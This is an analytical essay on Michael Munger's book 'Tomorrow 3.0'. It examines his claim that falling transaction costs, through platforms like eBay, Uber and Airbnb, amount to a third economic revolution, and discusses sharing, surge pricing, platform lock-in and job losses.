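# Michael Munger's "Tomorrow 3.0": transaction costs and the third economic revolution

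## Transaction costs and the three economic revolutions

*Tomorrow 3.0: Transaction Costs and the Sharing Economy* (2018) is a short book by Michael Munger, an economist and political scientist at Duke University. Munger argues that a third economic revolution has begun, comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that its entrepreneurs make money by reducing transaction costs instead of making new products. He studied for his doctorate under Douglass North, a Nobel laureate who did much to bring transaction costs into economic history. The book grew out of a 2014 conversation on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. Makings (2014), in *The sharing economy*, quotes Munger telling Roberts that companies like Uber and Airbnb matter because their technology cuts transaction costs and they put idle resources to use. Munger published two articles titled *Tomorrow 3.0*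 in 2016, one for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, and one for the journal *The Independent Review*. The book's six chapters begin with a sketch of the coming economy and a history of the division of labour, then cover middlemen, Uber as a case study, and jobs, and end with "the day after tomorrow".

### Why firms exist, and why people own saws

Transaction costs are the costs of arranging and completing an exchange, as distinct from the cost of producing the thing exchanged. The idea comes from Ronald Coase, who as a young man in the early 1930s travelled to the United States and interviewed the heads of companies. According to Munger (2021), in *The Sharing Economy*, Coase wanted to know why firms exist if prices and markets coordinate the work of great numbers of strangers as well as economists say they do. Inside a firm, hardly anyone consults a price.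 After a worker fits two screws to an appliance, a conveyor takes the half-finished frame to the next worker without any sale between them, and a foreman decides where each worker stands.

Coase answered in a 1937 article that using the market is itself costly. As Martin Ricketts explains in *Forever Contemporary* (2016), an Institute of Economic Affairs collection of essays on Coase, a company that bought every step of production outside would have to choose a supplier and negotiate terms each time. Employees instead agree, for a regular wage, to follow instructions within certain limits. A firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as making that transaction on the market. If the cost of using the market falls, firms buy in more of what they used to do themselves.

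Munger thinks Coase would today ask instead why people own things they could rent. In the think-tank article *Tomorrow 3.0*, he uses himself as an example. He owns a circular saw that he uses two or three times a year, but he rents a car when he flies to Oklahoma to give lectures. He wants the saw only to cut boards and the car only to get around, but renting a saw is more trouble. The car-hire company has his preferences and payment details on file and texts him the number of the parking space, while nobody has done the same for saws. Munger applies Coase's reasoning about how firms choose between making and buying to how households choose between owning and sharing, by which he mostly means renting.

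This logic does not favour renting as such, and Munger's best historical evidence only partly supports his case. He reports that in 1920 more than three-quarters of people in England lived in homes that someone else owned, whereas since the late 1970s about two-thirds have owned theirs. He attributes the change to rising incomes and to mortgages that became cheaper and easier to get. This supports his claim that the balance between owning and renting can shift a long way within a lifetime, but here it shifted towards owning, because buying became easier. His forecast that people will own less depends on the costs of renting falling faster than the costs of buying, and the same software that finds a saw to rent will also find a second-hand one for sale.

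What exactly counts as a transaction cost is harder to say than the short definition suggests, and Munger admits it. North distinguished four components: measuring what changes hands, enforcing the agreement, the attitudes people bring to the deal, and the size of the market. Munger prefers three. Triangulation is his word for buyer and seller finding each other and the product, and agreeing on terms; transfer covers delivery and payment; trust is each side's confidence that the other will do as agreed. In the book's first chapter, which a Moscow journal published in Russian as *Завтрашний день 3.0* (2019), he settles in a footnote for a subtraction:

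transaction costs = the consumer's total cost − the producer's cost of production

That is handy but too broad, since it would also count the seller's profit and any sales tax. Munger goes further and says that to a consumer every cost is a transaction cost, because the price, the queue and the inconvenience all stand between the buyer and the product. This seems right about shoppers, since a seller can win customers by saving them ten dollars' worth of inconvenience as well as by cutting the price by ten dollars. But his historical argument only works with the narrower meaning. Under the broad one, a machine that made cloth cheaper would also cut "transaction costs", and nothing would separate the second revolution from the third.

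The slides for Munger's talk *Polycentricity, Transaction Costs, and Sharing* (2018) use a toy example to show the value of cutting transaction costs. One person owns a widget and would sell it for any price above $1. Another would pay any price below $5. A sale would create $4 of value, but if arranging it costs $7, the two will never trade and have probably never thought of it. An entrepreneur then writes software that reduces the cost of arranging the sale to $1. The buyer pays $4, the seller gets $2, the entrepreneur keeps $1, and the last dollar covers the remaining transaction cost. Each of the three is $1 better off, though nobody has made a new widget. However good the software gets, they can never share more than the $4 of value the sale creates.

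### Farming, industry and cheaper exchange

Munger's first revolution is the Neolithic, when people switched from hunting and gathering to settled agriculture. It made cities possible and let populations grow large enough to transform the landscape. Many of the people who lived through it had worse food, worse hygiene and less freedom as a result. In his 2021 book, Munger cites the historian Yuval Harari, who argues that the average early farmer worked harder and ate worse than the average forager. The geographer Jared Diamond once called the move to farming a mistake. In the *Independent Review* article *Tomorrow 3.0*, Munger replies that it could only have been a mistake if there had been an alternative, and there was none. Farming societies had the advantage of scale in war and the products of specialised work, so only the most isolated tribes could keep living any other way.

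The second revolution, the Industrial Revolution, concentrated production in processes that combined division of labour with large amounts of capital. Liberty, nutrition and hygiene suffered at first, as they had in the previous revolution, but within a few generations poor people could buy things that the rich could not have bought a century earlier. According to the think-tank article, the population of England and Wales rose from 18 to 36 million between 1850 and 1910, and male life expectancy at birth rose from 41 to 56 years.

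In this scheme, division of labour is part of both revolutions rather than a separate stage, because a larger society can support narrower specialists. Munger illustrates this with music. A tribe of a hundred may include someone good at beating bones on a rock, and a clan of a thousand may include someone who can play the flute. A city of 100,000 has chamber orchestras, and a city of a million has a symphony orchestra with professional players.

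The third revolution is in transaction costs. In 2021 Munger called it the "platform revolution", where a platform is a physical or digital place in which different groups meet to transact. He writes in the book that it will rest on "innovations that focus on digital tools that reduce transaction costs" (quoted in Arnold Kling's review for Econlib). It should let people make better use of the things they already have. Munger expects it to hurt people who make new goods for a living, along with many service workers whose tasks software can take over.

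Munger uses cotton to show how such a revolution affects people. A small number of workers in Lancashire, he writes, used Samuel Crompton's spinning machine to make far more yarn than hundreds of people could on the older spinning jennies. Weavers made stronger and softer cloth from it, and the poor could afford clothes that only an elite had worn a hundred years before. But hundreds of thousands of spinners and weavers around the world lost their work, an estimate Munger suspects is too low. Higher productivity destroyed those jobs, not foreign competitors with cheaper labour, and Munger concludes that capitalism does not produce jobs and usually gets rid of them.

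Karl Marx saw the same process and forecast that machines would keep driving down real wages, meaning what a worker's pay will actually buy. Instead, prices dropped, money wages rose along with productivity, and growing wealth created new jobs for better-educated and better-paid workers. Munger dates the rise in real wages from the middle of the eighteenth century. That is hard to reconcile with his concession, in the *Independent Review* article, that people were worse off "for a few generations at least", long enough that a spinner who lost her living in 1800 could well have died before conditions improved.

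The cotton story illustrates the consequences of the third revolution better than its mechanism. Crompton's machine made yarn cheaper to produce, whereas Munger argues that the savings now come from lower transaction costs. His early example of such savings is money, which he calls the first "software". Specialists have to trade with strangers, and this costs them more as the group grows, so many societies invented money independently. Aristotle described how traders first weighed their metal and later stamped it to avoid weighing it. In Munger's analogy, the stamp is an instruction and the trader's mind is the computer that runs it. The analogy is loose, but it shows that a number on a coin or a note can be worth a great deal purely because of the trades it makes possible.

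### eBay, the smartphone and the app

Munger dates the start of the third revolution to about 1997 because of eBay, according to the notes for a podcast interview with him, *Episode #190*. The online auction site charged for making existing things easier to buy and sell, and manufactured nothing itself. In the first chapter he compares it to an imaginary heap of classified advertisements, except that a buyer can search the whole heap at once. When searching is that easy, a seller of odd and rare things no longer needs a large volume of sales to make the effort worthwhile.

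The date is approximate, since eBay had opened two years earlier under another name, and businesses of this kind already existed. A middleman profits by bringing buyers and sellers together without changing the product. By Munger's own account, bazaars, flea markets and auction houses like Sotheby's did this, so his 2021 statement that entrepreneurs can sell such a service by itself "for the first time in human history" goes too far. eBay extended the middleman's reach to sales too small for Sotheby's to profit from, such as that of a five-dollar teapot.

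Sellers on eBay give up ownership of their goods, so eBay is not an example of sharing either. Munger's slides present the middleman economy and the sharing economy as separate but interlocking phenomena. The middleman economy sells reductions in transaction costs, while the sharing economy sells access to excess capacity, which is the time or space in which a durable good stands unused. In 1997 only the middleman economy had arrived. Renting out a car for twenty minutes at a time became possible only with the smartphone.

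Munger draws on the software entrepreneur and investor Marc Andreessen for that later step. Andreessen wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2011 that software was "eating the world". Six decades after the first computers and two decades into the modern internet, he wrote, "all of the technology required to transform industries through software finally works", and he expected companies in the style of Silicon Valley to overturn many more industries within ten years. Munger explains this change in economic terms. The internet made communication very cheap. Smartphones then gave people a computer and a permanent connection in their pockets, so buyers and sellers no longer had to be at a desk. Apps supplied the instructions for matching them and handling the payment. As the developing world came online, the pool of possible trading partners grew, by his count, from 2 billion people to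 7 billion. He says software replaces people in transactions as automation does in production.

Andreessen was mainly interested in which companies would win, while Munger cares more about how people find out which transactions are worth making easier. His answer is permissionless innovation, the policy writer Adam Thierer's term for trying out new products without asking a regulator's approval. Munger supports it with an argument that the economist Armen Alchian made in 1950. Under uncertainty, nobody can deliberately maximise profit, because nobody knows which choice will bring it. Firms that happen to make money survive, the others disappear, and the survivors look as if they had planned their success. Munger compares this to the giraffe's long neck, which evolved without any giraffe intending it. In the same way, thousands of programmers write apps, and most are terrible, but a few turn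 out to be what many people wanted.

This part of the argument holds up well, and it explains why Munger cares so much about regulation. If success comes from many cheap attempts, a rule that makes each attempt expensive does harm that nobody can see, because the useful app never appears. The word "permissionless" is misleading, though, because Apple and Google decide what goes into their stores, even if an app developer may not need a licence from the state.

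### Does cheaper exchange belong in the same class?

Set out in order, the historical argument has five premises:

1. Farming and industry each remade economic life, at a heavy cost to many people at the time and to the benefit of those who came later.
2. They did so largely by letting more people cooperate and specialise.
3. Transaction costs still block a huge number of exchanges that would leave both sides better off.
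4. Phones, the internet and apps allow entrepreneurs to cut those costs and to profit from doing so.
5. The exchanges that this unblocks will change economic life about as much as farming or industry did.

The first premise is reasonable. The second is true but incomplete, since Crompton's workers produced more yarn mainly because they had a better machine. Full garages are evidence for the third, and Uber and Airbnb support the fourth for rides and rooms. The fifth, on which the word "revolution" depends, is the weakest. *Book Review* (2018), an early review on the blog Trotsky's Children, doubted it without giving a reason, though there are reasons to doubt it.

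The new revolution has a very large gain to match. The economists Carden and McCloskey estimate that the real incomes of the poorest people have risen between thirtyfold and a hundredfold since 1800. Sharing could do far less, even on very generous assumptions. If a household spent half its budget on things it could share, including housing, and platforms made them all free, it could buy twice as much of everything else, so its real income would double. That is a large gain, but it is nowhere near thirtyfold, and it could happen only once. As in the widget example, moving existing goods to the people who value them most can never yield more than the difference in what people would pay. Better machines have no such ceiling, because one improvement can follow another.

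Munger's argument about the middleman economy makes a better case for a large effect. Adam Smith taught that the size of the market limits the division of labour. If lower transaction costs let 7 billion people trade with one another where 2 billion did before, they can specialise more finely, produce more and go on improving, and then the gains do compound. This version of the claim could in principle reach the necessary scale, though it has little to do with idle drills. One of Munger's own examples shows its limits. He would happily pay someone from Chowmuhani in Bangladesh $5 a day to rake his leaves, and that person, who earns $3 a day at home, would happily accept. Pay rises of two-thirds could drive an economic revolution. The two could find each other and agree on a price by phone, but the worker would still have to get a visa and travel to North Carolina. The argument is strongest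 for work that can be done remotely, but some of the largest gaps between what people earn and what they could earn are due to barriers that software does little to lower.

Money raises a more awkward problem. By Munger's account, it greatly reduced the cost of exchange compared with barter, and no app has yet done as much for trade in general, but he does not count it among the revolutions. Either the list should have four entries, or a steep fall in transaction costs makes a revolution only when combined with something else, such as new ways of producing things. The second answer looks more plausible, and it would make lower transaction costs a contributor to the earlier revolutions rather than a third revolution of the same rank.

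Munger could reply that it is too early to tell. Farming spread slowly, industry made many lives worse before it made them better, and an observer in either period would have struggled to guess the outcome. That is fair, but it only protects the claim from refutation and gives no reason to believe it. People had also been waiting since well before the book came out. Around 2000, technology writers, including Venkatesh Rao, were already using Coase to forecast what the internet would do to the economy. Rao's essay on those hopes, *Transaction-Cost Utopias Reconsidered* (2022), is subtitled "The Coasean revolution isn't going according to plan".

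## Triangulation, transfer and trust: what a platform sells

Munger argues that companies like Uber sell relief from the costs of triangulation, transfer and trust. In his 2021 book he adds a standard for each. Buyer and seller should know who and where the other is, delivery and payment should happen at once and almost unnoticed, and each side should be able to rely on the terms without going to court. He calls any system that solves all three problems for other people's exchanges a platform.

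Munger is inconsistent about where agreeing on a price belongs. In the book's first chapter he puts it under triangulation. In a 2018 interview with Free Thoughts, a podcast of the libertarian Cato Institute, he put it under transfer, and he did so again in 2021 when he described an app for borrowing a stranger's dog. The inconsistency matters little, since somebody has to settle the price either way, but it suggests that the three headings work better as a checklist for a would-be middleman than as quantities to measure separately.

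### A drill for $2.50

The book opens with Munger imagining that he needs a drill to assemble some furniture. He uses an app to rent one. A car brings the drill from a tool warehouse to a locker near his home, the driver sets a code, and Munger's phone buzzes. When he finishes, he puts the drill back in the locker, which alerts another driver nearby. The rental costs $2.50, and he spends less than a minute ordering, collecting and returning the drill.

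The app handles triangulation, because it already has his location and his preferred kind of drill, and it gives him a price without haggling. The locker and the two cars handle transfer. Munger says least about trust. The code keeps thieves out of the locker, but Munger does not explain who pays if the drill comes back broken. His later remarks on tool libraries, whose members lend one another tools for free, suggest some answers. Members could each post a $100 bond, and sensors could record when a tool was damaged, and so who had it at the time.

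The $2.50 fee is also very low for two car journeys, a locker and wear on a commercial-quality drill. Munger suggests in the 2021 book that a driver could drop off a tool while carrying a passenger, and that many renters would share the cost of the tool. The fee therefore depends on a busy city with a steady stream of customers.

Munger told Free Thoughts that Americans own 110 million power drills, and that half of these are used for 30 minutes or less in their lifetime. He admitted that the number was "one of the tropes of this literature", and the first chapter gives a lower one, at least 80 million. The chapter also counts about 50,000 self-storage sites in the United States. Storing goods wastes space and ties up money, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *The perils and promise of the sharing economy*, a summary of a talk by Munger. He pays nearly £120 a month for a storage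 unit that contains, among other things, an outboard motor worth £1,000, although he has no boat.

Low use does not prove waste, though, since people buy fire extinguishers and hope never to use them. Some critics of the drill example argued that people would already be renting drills if it made sense. Munger accepts this for the ways of renting that existed at the time, but replies that entrepreneurs change how people rent.

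The choice between owning and renting comes down to a comparison of yearly costs. Owning is the better choice if:

yearly cost of owning < uses per year × (rental fee + transaction cost per rental)

The left side includes storage and the purchase price spread over the life of the drill. The transaction cost on the right is the time, effort and worry of each rental, expressed in money. Suppose a drill costs $10 a year to own and store, its owner would use it twice a year, and each rental costs $2.50. Two rentals come to $5 in fees, so owning is cheaper only if the transaction cost of each rental is more than $2.50. For someone who values her time at $20 an hour, that is seven and a half minutes. A trip to a hire shop takes longer, so she buys a drill. With Munger's app, each rental would take one minute, worth about 33 cents to her, so she would rent.

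Small changes reverse the result. If she needs a drill four times a year, the fees alone come to $10, and she should own one if renting is any trouble. The same is true at two uses a year if a cheap drill costs her only $5 a year. But owning takes some effort too. Munger points out that an owner in effect rents from himself, and still has to go to the garage and find the drill among the other tools.

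Munger recognises that some idle things are not worth sharing. His kitchen drawers hold far more forks than he and his wife need, but forks are so cheap that no app could make it worth renting them out. His food mixer is more promising, because it was expensive, he rarely uses it, and he knows in advance when he will want it. Cars and homes are the best candidates, because they are valuable and often sit unused. By this standard the drill is an awkward leading example, since a basic one has more in common with the forks than with the car.

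### Why a spare room can be cheaper than a hotel

Cars and homes have another advantage, which is that their owners don't need to charge much. Marginal cost is the cost of providing one more ride or one more night. Average cost also includes a share of the expenses the provider has to pay anyway. A hotel exists only to sell nights, so its prices must cover its average cost, including the mortgage, heating, maintenance and wages. A man who lives in his flat already pays the mortgage and the bills. If he goes away for a week, anything a guest pays him above the cost of cleaning is a gain.

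Munger gives the example of a student who paid £200 for a bicycle and is going home for three months. Storing it would cost her £15 a month, but someone would rent it from her for £2 a month. The rent is far too low to recover the £200, but she has already spent that money. Renting the bicycle out saves her £45 in storage charges and earns her £6, so she is £51 better off than if she had stored it.

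The same reasoning applies to an Uber driver who would own a car anyway. The fare only has to cover petrol, wear and the driver's time. Munger told Free Thoughts that a taxi has no other use, so its fares have to pay for the whole vehicle. Uber's founders, Travis Kalanick and Garrett Camp, first thought of sharing the cost of a driver, a Mercedes and a garage space, before they realised that they could build software for people who already had cars.

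The difference is less clear-cut than Munger makes it sound. He describes a restaurant in a New England resort that stays open in January with hardly a customer. The owner has to pay the rent and heat the building to stop the pipes freezing whether or not the restaurant opens, so opening is worthwhile if the takings cover the food, the staff and a little of the rent and heating. Hotels can discount empty rooms for the same reason, but over the years they have to recover their full costs, as does anyone who buys a car to drive for Uber.

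Some Airbnb hosts are in the hotel's position as well. Munger explains why in his 2021 book. A landlord who could get £1,500 a month from a long-term tenant might get £200 a night from tourists, or £4,000 for 20 nights a month. He cites a 2018 British parliamentary paper that reported more than 60,000 such rentals in London, many of them owned by sizeable businesses, compared with about 200,000 hotel rooms. Munger blames restrictions on building new homes. He may be right about the shortage, but a flat taken away from a tenant was not standing idle. The marginal-cost argument works for a family that lets its home while away during the Olympics, but not for a landlord whose business depends on tourists paying more than residents.

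### What Uber and Airbnb provide

Neither company needs to own the cars or the homes. In Munger's analysis, they sell the following:

| Cost | Uber | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|
| Triangulation | Finds a nearby driver by GPS and quotes a fare | Shows which homes are available and where |
| Transfer | Gives the driver the route and handles the fare and tip | Handles the payment between guest and host |
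| Trust | Shows the driver's name and registration, keeps personal details on file and collects ratings | Gives each side access to people whom the company has checked and others have reviewed |

Ratings partly replace taxi inspectors. Uber cuts off drivers whose average over their last 500 trips falls below a local minimum, though they can apply to return after taking a course. This makes passengers safer, but it gives whoever sets the minimum a great deal of power. The economists Lilico and Sinclair, whom Munger quotes, warn that people shut out of a platform may never get back in, because they can no longer earn the ratings needed to restore their reputation.

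The names and profiles that reassure some passengers can also lead drivers to turn others away. In a footnote to the first chapter, Munger cites a 2016 study by Ge and colleagues in which drivers cancelled more often on passengers with African-American-sounding names. He notes that taxi drivers discriminate too.

Uber also sets the price of the ride, which fits poorly with Munger's description of the company as a pure middleman. An eBay seller can choose an asking price, but Uber's algorithm calculates the fare from the location, the number of people requesting rides and the number of cars nearby. When there are too few cars, the fare goes up (surge pricing). The available cars then go to riders willing to pay the higher fare, which also gives more drivers a reason to come.

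Munger argues that taxis have always had surge pricing in another form:

consumer price = meter price + waiting time + search costs

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a taxi fare is $20 on a wet Saturday night, but passengers wait so long that they also lose $20 worth of time. They give up $40 in money and time, and the driver receives half. If the fare rises to $40 and the queue disappears, passengers give up the same total, but the driver gets all of it. More drivers then go out to work, which should bring the fare down again. Munger says that consumers pay the same with or without surge pricing. If extra drivers do appear, he has understated his case, because the total should fall.

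But the total does not show who gains and who loses. Most people can wait in the rain, but some cannot afford another $20. The question became heated in December 2014, when a gunman took hostages in central Sydney and thousands of people tried to leave at once. One regular customer complained that Uber was charging four times the normal rate, with a minimum of $100. Munger replies that the high fares brought drivers into an area that everyone else was trying to leave. He finds it strange that most people admire such a driver less than a neighbour who watches the crisis on television and feels sorry for the victims.

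This is a good defence of paying the drivers extra, but a weaker one of charging the passengers extra, because Uber could have paid the drivers' bonus itself. The company would then have needed another way to decide who got the first cars, though in an emergency many people would prefer a queue to higher fares.

### From the souk to Yelp

Middlemen were reducing all three costs long before phones. Munger's earliest example is the souk in Aleppo, which he dates to 4,000 years ago. A farmer carries thirty bags of wheat to a market full of other wheat sellers because buyers know where the market is and won't come looking for him in a field. Merchants can combine their goods into a caravan, which is cheaper to manage and defend than many separate shipments. Traders who expect to meet again have a reason to be honest, and the authorities provide some security.

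The Sears catalogue did the same for American farming families in the 1890s. By 1897 it listed more than 70,000 products, many of them from other manufacturers to whom Sears in effect sold space on its pages. Readers discovered products they had not known existed. Sears handled payment and delivery, lent money to customers who were seasonally short of cash, and gave refunds for faulty goods.

McDonald's mainly sells trust. A driver who stops in a strange town may suspect that one of the local restaurants is better, but cannot tell which. At McDonald's, the driver can expect at least an acceptable meal. Maintaining that trust is expensive, because the company has to police every franchise that might serve cold chips under its name. Munger argues that a review app like Yelp can help the driver find a good restaurant more cheaply.

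Aaron Powell, a host of Free Thoughts, was not convinced that this was new. He said that Yelp is also a brand people have to trust, and asked how reading its reviews differed from reading a restaurant critic in the *Washington Post*. Munger replied that the newspaper pays a professional for an opinion, while Yelp gives people access to other customers, who are unpaid. He said that software now lets private individuals deal directly with each other in ways that used to require a business, and called this "qualitatively different than anything that's ever happened before".

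That answers only half of Powell's question. It explains who writes the reviews, but readers still have to rely on Yelp to keep out fake ones. Peer-to-peer exchange itself is not new. Earlier in the interview, Munger agreed that classified advertisements, which let one stranger sell a guitar to another, were an excellent example of lower transaction costs.

The narrower claim that platforms help sellers too small to build their own brands still holds. McDonald's can afford to build a brand because it sells a vast number of meals, but a woman with one spare room cannot. Airbnb lets her use its brand and build her own record, even for a rental that might last two nights. Sears could never have listed that room in a catalogue that came out twice a year. Airbnb does for short rentals what eBay did for the sale of a teapot, but rentals are harder because the owner needs to get the property back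 in good condition.

### When reputations lock people in

Powell then asked whether all this would protect the companies that had built large networks first. "Yes, it does, and it could be a catastrophe," Munger replied, and he called this the best objection. He imagined launching an app that was far better than Airbnb. Guests and hosts would both stay away because nobody on it had reviews, and without users it could not collect any. He said he would want to see 20 or 30 reviews before sleeping in a flat that a stranger had the key to.

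His 2021 book explains why trust is a greater obstacle to a large platform's rivals than triangulation or transfer. Software that can process 10,000 transactions a day can process a million at little extra cost, so a large platform has an advantage in triangulation and transfer too. But a rival with enough money can buy servers and write code, while it cannot buy years of other people's experiences with particular hosts.

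Others share Munger's worry. In *Competition and the industrial challenge for the digital age*, the economist Jean Tirole says the standard view among economists is that many industries now tend towards a single winner. One reason he gives is that people join Facebook or Twitter because others are already there. Stored reviews also make it harder to switch platforms, since even users who agreed to move together would have to leave their records behind.

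The danger is probably greater for homes than for rides. Munger writes that a start-up would find it very difficult to overcome Uber's stock of ratings. But he also told Free Thoughts that he once thought of an app to compare Uber with its rival Lyft, then found that one had existed for five years. Passengers who compare prices before each trip are not locked in to either company. They also need less reassurance for a short ride than for a night in a stranger's flat.

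In the 2021 book, Munger argues that regulators should limit the power of platforms, especially their political power, rather than their size. He argues that any platform is a monopoly within its own boundaries and is useful for that reason. If a regulator split Airbnb in two, each half would have fewer homes to search and fewer reviews to rely on. In *To Manage Platforms, We Must Abandon the Idea of "Perfect" Competition*, he also rejects the textbook ideal of many small sellers, none of whom can influence the price.

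The case of Flytenow supports his concern with political power. The website let private pilots offer spare seats to passengers who shared the cost of the flight, until American regulators stopped it. One of its founders blamed lobbying by airlines and charter companies. A dominant platform could also lobby against its challengers.

Munger's answer is incomplete as a policy, however, because he states it in the book's summary without saying which powers regulators should limit or how. His last chapter mostly attacks the opposing view, including a 2020 report in which the Democratic staff of a congressional subcommittee argued that competition law should protect workers, independent businesses and democratic ideals as well as consumers. He then concedes that nobody has solved the problems of who controls personal data and who can ban users from a platform. Power is also hard to separate from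 size because, by his own account, a platform's size brings in the reviews that keep rivals out.

Letting hosts take their reviews to a rival site would fit Munger's principle well. Airbnb could stay as large as its users wanted but would find it harder to hold on to them. Munger does say that reputations should be portable in some way, but he has in mind something broader, such as a good record on Airbnb helping a person get a loan. He fears that this could lead to a general score like China's social credit system, with almost everything people do open to judgement. That is a good reason not to combine ratings from unrelated parts of life, but it is no objection to letting a host move her reviews between rental sites.

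## Less ownership, fewer jobs and a basic income

Munger expects cheap rental to reduce how much people own and then how many of them have jobs, until many need another source of income. He predicts at the end of the book's first chapter, in a passage Kling quotes in his Econlib review, that by the end of the century "the idea of ownership will seem quaint and archaic" and very few people under thirty will have driving licences or jobs. Cheap rides could make licences rare almost by themselves, but the disappearance of jobs depends on several things besides lower transaction costs.

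### Fewer goods, used harder

Since people want the use of durable goods rather than the goods themselves, Munger expects cheap rental to leave households with fewer things, each used more intensively. Pamela Hobart's review *In the Economy of the Future, You Won't Own Your Kitchen* gives the example of a baby swing that she bought for about $150, used for a few months and kept in her Brooklyn flat for her next child. She estimates that the space it occupied cost her $126 in rent over two years.

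The fall in factory output would depend on how products wear out. Munger imagines a rental drill that serves three customers a day and wears out within about six months. That is roughly 550 uses. A hundred households that each rented it twice a year would take almost three years to wear it out. If each household instead bought a drill and replaced it every 15 years, together they would buy six or seven a year. Renting would reduce drill sales by about 95 per cent.

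Sharing reduces production much less for cars than for drills. A car wears out largely through mileage, so three people who share one will wear it out about three times as fast, and carmakers will sell nearly as many. Uber drivers also add miles by driving between passengers. Cheap rental therefore does most to reduce the production of goods that age in storage rather than wear out through use. Manufacturing would collapse generally only if most goods were like drills in this respect, and cars, which are among the best candidates for sharing, are not.

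Munger expects renting to lead to better drills, whereas one interviewer worried that drills would stop improving because makers would sell fewer and have less money for research. A household drill may sit in a cupboard for 15 years, so its maker competes mainly on price. Contractors wear their drills out quickly and look for a better one each time, and a rental company would do the same. If a better motor costs $1 million to develop, it adds $1 to the cost of each drill when a million are made, and $20 when 50,000 are made. Over 550 rentals, $20 is less than 4 cents per use, which the rental company can easily afford. Munger accepts that the cheap, flimsy drill would disappear and says "good riddance", but people who live too far from a rental locker might miss it.

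He also accepts that some things, such as toothbrushes, will never be worth sharing. He sees status as less of an obstacle, because societies decide what confers it. In his 2021 book, he writes that he posts pictures of his house and car on social media, while his sons post pictures of hang-gliding in Nepal. This argument assumes that people will come to value experiences over possessions, which lower transaction costs do not guarantee. Munger himself says that young people in expensive cities own less partly because their homes are so small.

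The forecast also cannot be true of everyone, since somebody has to own what other people rent. Hobart suspects that large companies will buy durable goods and rent them out by drone, which would look more like a high-tech furniture rental shop than a new kind of economy. Munger hopes that individuals will rent out their goods too, and has suggested that a person might live on the income from renting out a drill once prices fall far enough. At three $2.50 rentals a day, the drill would bring in about $2,700 a year, before the owner paid for delivery or a new drill every six months.

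### Bank machines and ordering kiosks

In the book's opening scene, the working week has shrunk to two days and most people earn far less, but prices have fallen even further. According to the summary of Munger's *Independent Review* article, many people lose their jobs as demand for manufactured goods falls, but prices, adjusted for quality, fall too. If a worker's pay halves and prices drop by 60 per cent, she can buy 25 per cent more than before. But Munger recognises that low prices are little help to somebody with no pay. By 2021 he was less sure that even those who keep their jobs would be better off, and called the effect on real wages "ambiguous, but unsettling".

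Munger's evidence that jobs are disappearing comes mostly from factories. He writes that over twenty years manufacturing employment fell from about 18 million to just over 10 million in the United States, and from 3.8 million to 2.5 million in Britain, while the value of American output kept rising. The second American figure is too low, since official counts stayed above 11 million, but the decline was real. It came mainly from automation and growing imports, and had little to do with renting. Munger also assumes that services, where software is replacing people too, will no longer absorb those who lose factory work.

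He tests this on two examples that point in opposite directions. Cash machines seemed certain to replace bank tellers. Instead, he says, a branch could now operate with one or two people, the number of branches almost doubled, and employment rose. The effect on jobs depends on a simple product:

jobs = workers per outlet × number of outlets

The economist James Bessen, who made the example well known, found that the average American urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches grew by 43 per cent. Together, these changes imply that about 93 per cent of the original number of tellers remained. New branches therefore made up for most of the jobs lost to cash machines, though Munger exaggerates the growth in branches. The later history is worse for his optimistic example. Customers began to bank on smartphones, which are central to the revolution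 Munger describes, banks closed branches, and the number of American tellers has fallen by more than a third since about 2010.

Ordering kiosks are Munger's pessimistic example. He says that when Seattle raised its minimum wage above $13 an hour, restaurants had good reason to have customers enter their own orders. He claims that hundreds lost their jobs, and he does not expect kiosks to create work elsewhere in fast food. His reasoning is plausible. Replacing some bank tellers made new branches affordable because tellers were a large part of a branch's cost, but a restaurant with a kiosk still has to pay for its kitchen, food and rent.

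Research on Seattle is inconclusive. University of Washington economists reported in 2017 that hours in low-wage jobs fell by about 9 per cent after the minimum wage rose to as much as $13, but their data left out businesses with several sites, including many fast-food chains. A Berkeley team studied the city's restaurants that year and found no significant loss of jobs. Neither group measured the effect of kiosks. The example also mixes two causes, because a higher minimum wage makes machines more attractive even if they have not become cheaper.

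Lower transaction costs remove some of the work of taking orders and payments. But total employment would fall only if customers spent the money they save on things that need hardly any human labour. In the past they did not, which is why new jobs appeared. Munger thinks this time may be different but admits he doesn't know. He describes the difficulty of talking to a former hosiery worker in a North Carolina county that used to have 10,000 manufacturing jobs and now has 1,500. If he says things will get better because they always have, but cannot explain how, he sounds like "some kind of crazy mystic".

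### Saltation and separation

Munger expects the gains and losses to cut across national borders. He uses the term "saltation" for a leap past the usual stages of economic development. He thinks that even under a corrupt government, people can now copy ideas from anywhere and use software in place of some of the institutions that economists have long told poor countries to build first, such as reliable courts, banks and government. His example is Parisa, a woman in Herat, Afghanistan, who could not go to school. She took a coding class on her smartphone, wrote apps, was paid in bitcoin, and eventually earned what would be a good income in a rich country.

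Her story shows that lower transaction costs can connect a talented person to distant customers. They can do so for a whole country only if the government leaves those connections alone. Software may replace a good bank, but it gives people little protection from hostile police. In 2022 the Taliban closed cryptocurrency exchanges in Herat and arrested dealers.

Separation affects people the new economy leaves behind, often through no fault of their own. Munger thinks those most at risk are people who cannot program and have no car or home to rent out. This is in tension with his forecast that fewer people will own such things, because fewer could then earn money from them. The two processes explain why he expects inequality to grow within countries rather than between them. A coder in Herat catches up with coders in California, while a seamstress in Herat and a cashier in California both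 fall behind.

Munger is not convinced that separation is inevitable, and argues that gloomy accounts of middle-class pay leave out how much people now get free from services like Wikipedia. His hopeful model of work is Hollywood, where specialists in some 170 trades gather for a film, work for about six months and then disperse until the next job. He thinks that if prices keep falling, one such job every other year might be enough to live on. But that would suit people who already have a rare skill, not those he expects to be left behind.

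### Uber drivers and taxi rules

Munger does not think Uber's drivers are its employees, because he sees Uber as a pure middleman. According to the notes for *Episode #190*, he has written that calling them employees is like saying that Rotten Tomatoes, a film-review site, makes movies. He concedes that some drivers may have a bad deal, but he regards Uber as a symptom of economic change and values the freedom it gives drivers to choose their hours.

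The comparison is weak because Uber sets fares and removes drivers with low ratings, while Rotten Tomatoes does not set ticket prices or stop a studio from releasing films after bad reviews. Munger says in the first chapter that Uber is in effect firing the drivers it removes. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court gave weight to Uber's control over fares and its use of ratings when it ruled that the drivers who had sued were "workers". This category falls between employees and the self-employed and carries a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay. Drivers can still decide when to work, which few employees can do, so an intermediate category seems sensible.

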